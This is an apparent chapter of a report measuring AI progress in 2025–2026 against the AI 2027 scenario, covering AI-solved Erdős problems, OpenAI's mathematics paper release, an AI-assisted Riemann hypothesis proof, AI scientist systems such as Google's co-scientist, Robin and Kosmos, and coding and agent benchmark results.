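| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
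| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

GPT-6 Astra solved one problem on all six attempts, which would almost never happen if every problem had an equal 3% chance on each attempt. A few problems were well within its reach, but most were far beyond it. The success rate on a list like this therefore mainly measures how many of the problems a model can solve at all, and repeating the attempts adds much less than it would if the failures were bad luck. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

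The test is harder than the mathematics alone because it requires a Lean proof. The unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money writing it up, so 3% probably underestimates what GPT-6 Astra could prove.

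### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. It also disclosed how many problems it had given its model, which companies rarely do. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke down the figures in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and settled special cases of another 27% (about 100). About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for work at this level. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for objects that disprove a conjecture, as AlphaEvolve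 might.

As with AlphaProof, a Lean proof settles the original problem only if the formal statement matches it, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had finished checking the match. The proofs without Lean versions needed human readers, and there were too few for 722 papers at once. Some results also relied on others in the release. The solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depended on two new theorems that outsiders had not yet confirmed.

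The release makes it possible to compare success rates over four lists, all from 2026.

| Month | System | Problems attempted | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini, run by Google DeepMind | 700 marked open on Bloom's site | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind's proof agent | 353 Erdős statements already in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, run by Epoch AI | 68 that Bloom chose as important and hard | 2 | 3% |
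| October | OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 6% |

These shares do not form a clean trend because the lists differ so much. The nine statements in May covered only seven problems, and the agent had fully settled just four of those beyond dispute. Bloom included a problem among the 68 only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The share rose fairly slowly over the year, but the problems became much harder, and Leech and colleagues described many on the October list as major.

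Tao's estimate of 1% to 2% was therefore roughly accurate for most of the year, and his warning about publicity was right. But a low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap and a computer can recognise the ones that succeed. Leech and colleagues estimated that each October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can afford to fail on 94% of the problems it tries and still solve more than 200.

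A fixed list of problems gives the clearest measure of change as models improve. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to the *FrontierMath Erdős* web page. In August, nobody had solved any. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard before then.

### The Riemann hypothesis

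The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extended to nearly all complex numbers s. The function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis states that every zero in this strip lies on its centre line, where the real part is ½.

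Before October 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows towards nothing. One paper in OpenAI's release proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip. There are about 2.8 × 10^14 primes below 10^16. Ignoring slower-growing factors, the new theorem limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to about 10^14, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10^8. OpenAI said this result did not come from its usual procedure, which probably means it took much more than three hours.

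On 20 November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude released the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that his own computer checks had confirmed both results, along with a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

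In the terms of Tao's log, this was a guided proof. Alpöge described steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge's expert judgment helped determine the approach, and it is hard to say how far Claude would have got without it.

Sixteen months earlier, just after the 2025 Olympiad results, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Willison (2025) reproduces his reasons. Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt also listed obstacles that he thought AI faced in many other jobs as well as in mathematics, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of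 training data.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in July 2025. No public model had earned even a bronze medal at that Olympiad under MathArena's conditions, and Litt added that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear. His argument still implied a much longer wait than 16 months.

He measured the distance in human working time. Even an optimistic forecast on that scale would have missed what happened. If the length of task that AI could manage had doubled every four months, the faster of METR's two trends for coding, it would have grown sixteenfold by November 2026, from an hour and a half to about a day. But a time horizon assumes a fixed success rate, while a famous conjecture has to be solved only once, however many attempts fail. The First Proof tests had already suggested that human working time is also a poor guide to what is hard for AI.

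Unclear rewards were also less of an obstacle than they seemed. Litt was describing research as a whole, including the choice of questions and concepts, but the Riemann hypothesis had been precisely stated for 167 years, and Lean can check whether a formal proof of it is valid.

Litt had changed his view well before the proof appeared. In early 2026, after analysing First Proof's first results, he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". He told Quanta Magazine that he would be shocked if, within 20 years, AI were not producing mathematics that was better in many measurable ways than every human mathematician's. In the same article, Tao compared the AI of the time to jumping robots that could clear a six-foot wall but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math." The Riemann hypothesis was resolved before the end of that year.

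## Claims of AI-assisted discovery in the natural sciences

Claims that AI has made discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics depend on checks that are slower or less certain than those for formal proofs, which a computer can verify using software such as Lean. No program can tell whether a drug will help patients, for example. In 2025 several organisations presented "AI scientists", systems that divide research among many copies of a language model. These systems produced plausible ideas, quick analyses of data, and a few new findings that held up in tests on cells.

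### What the AI did and how people checked it

The 2025 claims range from finding a forgotten paper to running a whole study, and the checks varied as widely.

| What the AI did | Example | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Found existing results | GPT-5's searches on the Erdős problems | Mathematicians read the papers |
| Proposed an explanation | Google's AI co-scientist, on how bacteria share genes | Comparison with an unpublished experiment |
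| Proposed a new use for a drug | The co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin | Tests on cells in a laboratory |
| Analysed data | Edison Scientific's Kosmos | Experts tried to reproduce the findings |
| Designed a molecule | Insilico Medicine's rentosertib | Clinical trials |
| Ran a whole study | Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 | Reviewers for a workshop |

A test on cells can show that a drug affects those cells, but most of the work of developing a treatment remains. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that people should ask what level of claim a check supports, since nearly every system now has some kind of check.

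AI has automated research most fully where the experiments are computer programs. *The more you automate, the less you see* compares seven AI scientist systems. The three that can generate hypotheses, run experiments and write papers all work in computer science.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's *We're launching a new AI system for scientists* (February 2025) introduced the co-scientist as a tool for experts that was "not meant to automate the scientific process". Two months later, AI 2027 cited the co-scientist as a sign that AI already had some basic research taste.

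A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. Another criticises them using web searches. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs and updates their scores in the way chess ratings are updated. Other agents improve the hypotheses and pass on lessons from the comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

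In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that, on average across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's ideas kept rising as the system used more computation. But the ratings come from the system's own tournament, so they show only that a language model preferred the later ideas.

Human experts were less impressed. The experts who had set 11 biomedical problems ranked four AI systems' answers from 1 (best) to 4. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5.

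Laboratory tests are better evidence. The co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses relevant to patients. Some combinations worked better than the drugs did separately. A few of the suggestions already had supporting laboratory evidence.

In another test, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two drugs from his own reading, and the co-scientist chose three. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that neither of Peltz's choices helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of the co-scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate.

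This is encouraging, but five drugs are too few to compare a person with a machine. If two of the five were going to work no matter who picked them, both would be among the co-scientist's three 30% of the time by chance. In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz also said that his carefully prepared prompt specified the area of biology and the experimental method, which narrowed the search.

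### The bacterial gene-transfer test

The co-scientist's best-known success concerns the spread of genes between bacteria, a process that can make them resistant to antibiotics. Most phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that injects it into a cell. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can make heads but not tails. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out that cf-PICIs came to be in so many species because their heads attach to tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria.

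Penadés put the question to the co-scientist in 2024, before the team had published its finding. Within two days the system returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the finding. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés suspected someone had broken into his computer and wrote to Google to check.

The co-scientist had not seen the result, but Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the researchers gave it their question, the introduction to their paper and its list of references. They had also published much of the answer two years earlier. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023) showed that cf-PICIs make their own heads, need only phage tails to form complete particles, and occur in two very different groups of bacteria. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from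 phages of other species.

Critics could therefore fairly say that the AI had combined published facts, but a lot of good scientific thinking does the same, and the 2023 findings alone did not explain how cf-PICIs crossed between species. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) add in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the co-scientist's five hypotheses opened new lines of work in their laboratories.

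The popular comparison between the AI's two days and the team's decade is misleading. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) describes how the team arrived at the same hypothesis from its own earlier study and then investigated it. Much of the decade must have gone into experiments testing the hypothesis, none of which the co-scientist did. Penadés still thought that having the idea at the start would have saved his team years, presumably by sparing them some wrong turns.

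One question is too few to estimate the co-scientist's success rate. When the system launched, outsiders also had no easy way to test it on other questions. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the original study was "more of a showcase paper" and that scientists would have to work with Google to replicate it. *Nature* published a paper on the system in May 2026, and Google DeepMind (2026) began offering it to individual researchers.

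### Robin and an eye disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced Robin in May 2025. Robin also suggests experiments, but it can then analyse the results and use them to choose what to test next. FutureHouse tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in rich countries. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. This process weakens with age, and weakens more in people with the disease.

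Given only the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). A language model compared the possible experiments in pairs, and the top-ranked one measured how well drugs improve the clearing of debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way.

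FutureHouse's researchers tested the top five in the laboratory and gave the measurements to Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch. One, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, helped the cells clear more. At Robin's suggestion, the researchers also measured which genes the drug had switched on, and found that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells had become three times as active. Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

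Finch calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same data found an increase of only 1.75-fold. Analysts have to choose which cells to exclude from such measurements, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that different choices can change the conclusion. Finch and the human analyst agreed that the drug helped, which is the more important result, but the fourfold difference between their estimates weakens the case for automated analysis.

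The evidence is also far from establishing a treatment. The researchers worked with cells in a dish and fed them beads that glow when swallowed. Robin had suggested real debris, but beads were easier to get. Nobody had tested the idea on an animal or a patient, yet the abstract describes ripasudil as a "novel treatment".

Ghareeb and colleagues are more careful about novelty elsewhere. Earlier researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, and a single paper had shown that Y-27632 helps this type of cell clear debris. Robin seems to have been the first to connect that effect with the dry form.

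Such connections can take people a long time to make. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of the cancer drug dabrafenib. Scientists understood its action on cells well by 2010, but they took another ten years to discover that the same action could protect hearing, and they did so by testing many drugs without a particular theory. A system that had read all the relevant papers might have suggested it sooner.

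*Nature* published the papers on Robin and the co-scientist on 19 May 2026. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) noted that both papers covered only biology, with mostly simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports that Robin's data-analysis agent scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and only 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks. People still need to check its work.

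### Kosmos and its error rate

Kosmos, which the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific released in November 2025, analyses data and searches the literature but does no laboratory work. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it carries out up to ten analysis or search tasks and records what it learned in a shared store called a world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then produces three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or its own code.

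Kosmos's citations let Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measure how often it was right, which few other developers have done. They asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or paper that Kosmos had cited for each. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
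| From the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so a reader should expect about five of them to be wrong. Errors are most common in interpretive statements, where a discovery would usually appear. The sample included only 19 of these, so the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and independent evaluators noticed that it tended to overstate its claims.

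Edison also reported that one Kosmos run did the equivalent of six months' work, the average estimate of seven research groups that collaborated on the project. Mitchener and colleagues separately calculated 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. On those assumptions, reading 1,500 papers takes more than half of the time, but few scientists would read that many to answer one question. The estimate is therefore a better measure of how much work Kosmos did than of how much time it would save.

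Of the seven results that illustrate what Kosmos can do, three reproduced findings that people had already made. In one, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded, as an unpublished study had, that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. In another, it confirmed that humidity during heating has a large effect on the quality of a type of solar cell. It also noticed that the current fell as solvent vapour increased, which nobody had reported before and the researchers later confirmed.

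Two further results added evidence for existing ideas about heart scarring and diabetes. In the heart study, Kosmos and a human analyst each identified 32 proteins that might cause or prevent scarring, and 31 were the same. But part of the analysis failed for technical reasons, and Kosmos still proposed a mechanism at a site in a gene where standard databases show no such effect. Another result was a new way to estimate when a process begins to fail in Alzheimer's disease.

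Kosmos's most original result was about why some brain cells are especially vulnerable to ageing. In mice, a family of genes called flippases became less active with age in the region where Alzheimer's damage first appears. Flippases keep a certain fat on the inner side of a cell's membrane, and immune cells eat cells that have this fat on the outside. Kosmos proposed that the brain's immune cells therefore destroy the vulnerable neurons. The researchers who had collected the data had not thought of this explanation.

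Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's mouse data, though the changes were smaller, and a similar one in samples from people with early Alzheimer's. These are good checks on whether the pattern is real, but they can't show that losing flippases kills the neurons. That would take an experiment that changed flippase activity and observed the effect.

### An AI-written paper passes peer review

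Sakana, a Japanese AI company, built a system that could carry out a whole study, though only in machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments. Its first version depended on code templates written by people. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a second version that does not need them. The new system writes several variants of an experiment, runs them, builds on the ones that work best, and writes up the results as a paper.

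Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the trial, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One paper, which reported that a training technique had not worked as hoped, received an average score of 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as agreed.

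A workshop accepts a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. Its staff had also chosen the three from a larger set. The paper's acceptance shows that an AI system could produce a modest but competent study from beginning to end, but not that the study was worth doing, and reviewers do not normally rerun experiments. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* also raised the worry that AI can write papers far faster than people can read them.

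### OpenAI's case studies and science test

OpenAI's main evidence on AI-assisted science in 2025 came from scientists who used an ordinary chatbot. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) collects short accounts from mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science. In one, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz gave GPT-5 an unpublished chart of a change in human immune cells, and within minutes it proposed a likely mechanism and an experiment to test it.

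The report is more modest than the post about the Erdős problems that Kevin Weil, one of the report's authors, had deleted a month earlier. It says GPT-5 contributed "new, concrete steps in ongoing research", and emphasises four new results, all in mathematics, which the human authors checked. As in mathematics, it is hard to know how typical the successes are. Half of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, and a collection of successful examples doesn't show how often GPT-5 wasted scientists' time.

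OpenAI followed with a test that does count failures, *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Former medallists and coaches wrote one part, which has new problems in the style of the international science olympiads. Scientists with doctorates or in doctoral training wrote the other, which has open-ended problems like those that come up within a research project. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research ones.

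Some of this gap may come from the grading. An olympiad answer is either right or wrong, but a research answer gets up to ten points for specified steps and counts as correct only if it earns at least seven. A model that earned six on every research problem would score zero. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the training methods. Even the research problems are easier than actual research because, as with First Proof, someone has already chosen the questions.

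Models continued to improve at science exams in 2026. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested 14 recent models on problems from 13 public competitions, with marks for each step. The best models scored high enough for medals in several of the international contests. Models were still weak at chemistry and at keeping long answers consistent. Olympiad medallists who examined the errors often found that a model had misread a figure or drawn a molecule incorrectly, and less often that it lacked the necessary knowledge.

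### How slow the physical checks are

Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines" because they make ideas easy to produce, while testing those ideas remains slow and expensive. Even in an automated laboratory, cells need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. Drugs take the longest to test, because people have to take them and doctors have to wait to see the effects.

Rentosertib is further along in development than any other drug in this section. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, was looking for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes how the company's software combined published papers with other data, estimated different targets' chances of success, and selected a protein called TNIK. The company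 then used generative AI to design rentosertib, which blocks TNIK.

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result was promising, but with only about 18 patients in each group, the trial could not establish that the drug works.

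Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first patient in a larger trial on 9 September 2026, which it described as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, or until about 2030. In AI 2027, new medicines arrive every week in 2028. Even a far more capable AI would have to shorten these trials or persuade regulators to do without them.

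Practical skill is another obstacle. AI models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, including questions about troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, tested whether this knowledge helped beginners in a real laboratory. In a preregistered trial, the team randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models.

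The AI made no significant difference to the share of novices who completed a core set of tasks, which was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but these differences could have been due to chance. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested only the models of mid-2025. Still, it is good evidence that a model's high score on a written test did not mean it could give beginners much practical help at the time.

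### A study that MIT disowned

For several months, a paper by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seemed to be the strongest evidence that AI was speeding up discovery in industry. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (November 2024) described an American company that gave an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists, in randomly chosen groups. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported its findings.

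In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public website that hosted it and said that the student was no longer at the university. The figures are therefore not usable as evidence. They had been persuasive partly because they appeared to measure how much more a large group of scientists achieves with AI than without it, which case studies can't do. Without them, very little evidence of that kind remained for the natural sciences in 2025.

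### How much was discovery

The co-scientist, Robin and Kosmos account for eleven of the results above. Four reproduced known findings, though one of these also included the new relationship in solar cells. Three added evidence for an existing idea or offered a new method of analysis. The other four were new claims about leukaemia drugs, liver drugs, ripasudil and ageing neurons. Researchers tested the three drug claims on cells, but tested the neuron claim only against more data.

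By a generous standard, about a third of these results were discoveries, and they were small. The three that passed a laboratory test all concerned the effect of a known drug on cells in a dish, and all came from connecting published facts and choosing well from a long list of candidates. Most of the rest was faster search and analysis, which can still be very useful to a scientist with too many papers to read and too many drugs to test, as the liver study suggests.

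At the end of 2025, AI's record in mathematics was not obviously better than its record in the natural sciences. A year later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the main news about these scientific systems was that *Nature* had published papers on two of them. The models behind the systems had improved enormously, but better models do not make cells grow faster or shorten clinical trials.

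## Coding and AI-research agents measured against the forecast

AI 2027 gave numerical forecasts for coding, hacking, computer use and machine-learning engineering, so these skills can be checked against the scenario more directly than mathematics and the natural sciences. Actual scores in 2025 were mostly somewhat below the forecasts. The scenario's plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, but the size of that speedup was much harder to measure, and the best estimates changed a great deal during 2026.

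### The team grades its own predictions

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The assessment converts each numerical prediction into a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

The team's headline estimate was that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI research begins to take off at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress takes 32 months, so the takeoff would begin at the end of 2027 and end in mid-2029. The team also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, and after allowing for that, it projected a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

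The 65% comes from grouping the predictions into categories, such as computing power and company finances, and then averaging the categories. Depending on the method, this gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team preferred the lower figure because it mainly wanted to know what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That is the right choice for comparing skills, but the large gap shows that any single figure is rough.

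Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions held up. Companies advertised assistants that could book a trip, and few people used them. Coding agents took on longer jobs and may have been slightly more reliable than the scenario predicted. However, the top American companies were closer together than predicted, within about two months of each other instead of three to nine.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It put reality about one month behind the scenario, but it covered only the predictions for the summer, which were the easiest to verify. The AI Futures Project repeated its own assessment in August 2026 and arrived at 70 to 90%, but it had dropped the mid-2025 test scores from its list of predictions. Those scores included one of the scenario's worst misses, so dropping them probably accounts for some of the improvement.

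### Software repair

That miss was on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% when the team forecast 85% by mid-2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the actual best score, 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. By the end of the year the best score was 80.9%, still below the mid-2025 forecast.

Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores stayed near 80%. Other analyses suggested that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, too few to explain this, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model Epoch AI had run. It suspected that either some problems were still hard for the models or the models had been unlucky.

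SWE-bench Verified also became less useful as scores rose. OpenAI concluded in early 2026 that some of the benchmark's checks were flawed and that models had seen solutions during training. METR asked software maintainers to review fixes that had passed the automatic checks, and they would have rejected about half. A fix can pass every check and still be badly written or break something the checks don't cover. Scores did fall short of the forecast, but the benchmark measures only part of what an employer would want from a coding agent.

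### How long a task AI can finish

The AI Futures Project estimated that METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace on one reading and 0.66 times on another.

The two figures for pace, 1.04 and 0.66, differ because they compare actual progress with different forecast curves. The team's April 2025 model produced many possible curves, and 1.04 is the pace against a typical one among those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. The 0.66 figure is the pace against the graph the team shared at the time, which showed a steeper curve because of an error. The team's newer model would give a figure between the two. The higher figure is the fairer test of the team's reasoning, but readers in 2025 saw the steeper curve.

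Even on the more generous reading, staying on schedule in 2026 required much faster growth. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, and tasks of an hour and ten minutes 80% of the time. The typical curve reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% by the end of the year. Reaching that level would take nearly seven doublings in ten months, or about one every six weeks.

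Measured growth was fast, but slower than the scenario forecast. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time from five and a half months to four (Kokotajlo) and four and a half (Lifland). They wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous few months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

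An agent's time horizon also varies widely with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the horizon at a 50% success rate is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. On a random sample of work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage six working weeks of easily checked work, but only four to six hours of an AI company's ordinary work.

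### The programming contest of September 2025

AI did extremely well at contest programming, the easiest kind of coding to check. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three university students share one computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems. A solution counts only if the program gives the right output on every hidden test. At the 2025 World Finals in Baku in September, the best student team solved 11.

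OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, under the same time limit as the student teams. GPT-5, which was already public, solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no student team solved. Two months earlier, both companies' models had failed to solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

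AI 2027 does not forecast contest results, but the results fit its description of Agent-1 as very quick at well-specified coding problems. They give little evidence of how useful Agent-1 would be in a research laboratory, where nobody writes hidden tests in advance.

### What 421 other forecasters expected

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, provides a better-documented set of forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 participants were early in their AI careers and had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their outlook was close to the AI 2027 team's. The table shows the participants' forecasts, not the scenario's.

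| Test | Best score at the time of the forecasts | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

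Some starting scores have two values because OpenAI announced o3 around the time the survey opened. The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too optimistic about software repair and too pessimistic about computer use. Their largest error was on hacking, where scores rose 20 points more than they expected. Many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, and some had not extended the existing trend.

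Two of the results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some other strong models on it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

The FrontierMath row is the closest thing to a mathematics forecast from people who shared the scenario's outlook. They expected a very large rise in the score, and it happened, even though faulty problems in the test held the final score down. This makes it less likely that AI 2027 left out a mathematics forecast because its authors expected slow progress in mathematics.

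### Agent-1's scores against real models

AI 2027's forecasts for Agent-1 were for early 2026. At the end of 2025, the best real scores were already close to the forecast on hacking and further behind on the other two tests.

| Test | Agent-1 in early 2026 | Best real score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 80% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 85% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.3 | 1.13 |

In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. GPT-5.2 had scored 47.3% on the corrected version three months earlier. GPT-5.4's score is above the 70% that AI 2027 gives for a typical skilled non-expert, but below Agent-1's.

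If the scenario was late on these tests, it was by months. These tests and the software-repair result support the grading's conclusion that the forecast was right about the direction of progress but somewhat too fast. The tests soon had little left to measure, and Anthropic wrote that its models were close to the maximum score on all its automated tests of AI research skill. Epoch AI pointed out that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once, so scoring above human experts does not mean that an AI can do their work.

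### Do developers work faster?

The best early evidence on how AI affects developers' speed came from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

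The scenario's authors had not seen this result when they wrote AI 2027, and it lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. They estimated that the benefit at the end of 2025 was roughly what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The speed-up of AI research did so badly in their grading mainly because it had grown during the year from a lower starting point than they had assumed.

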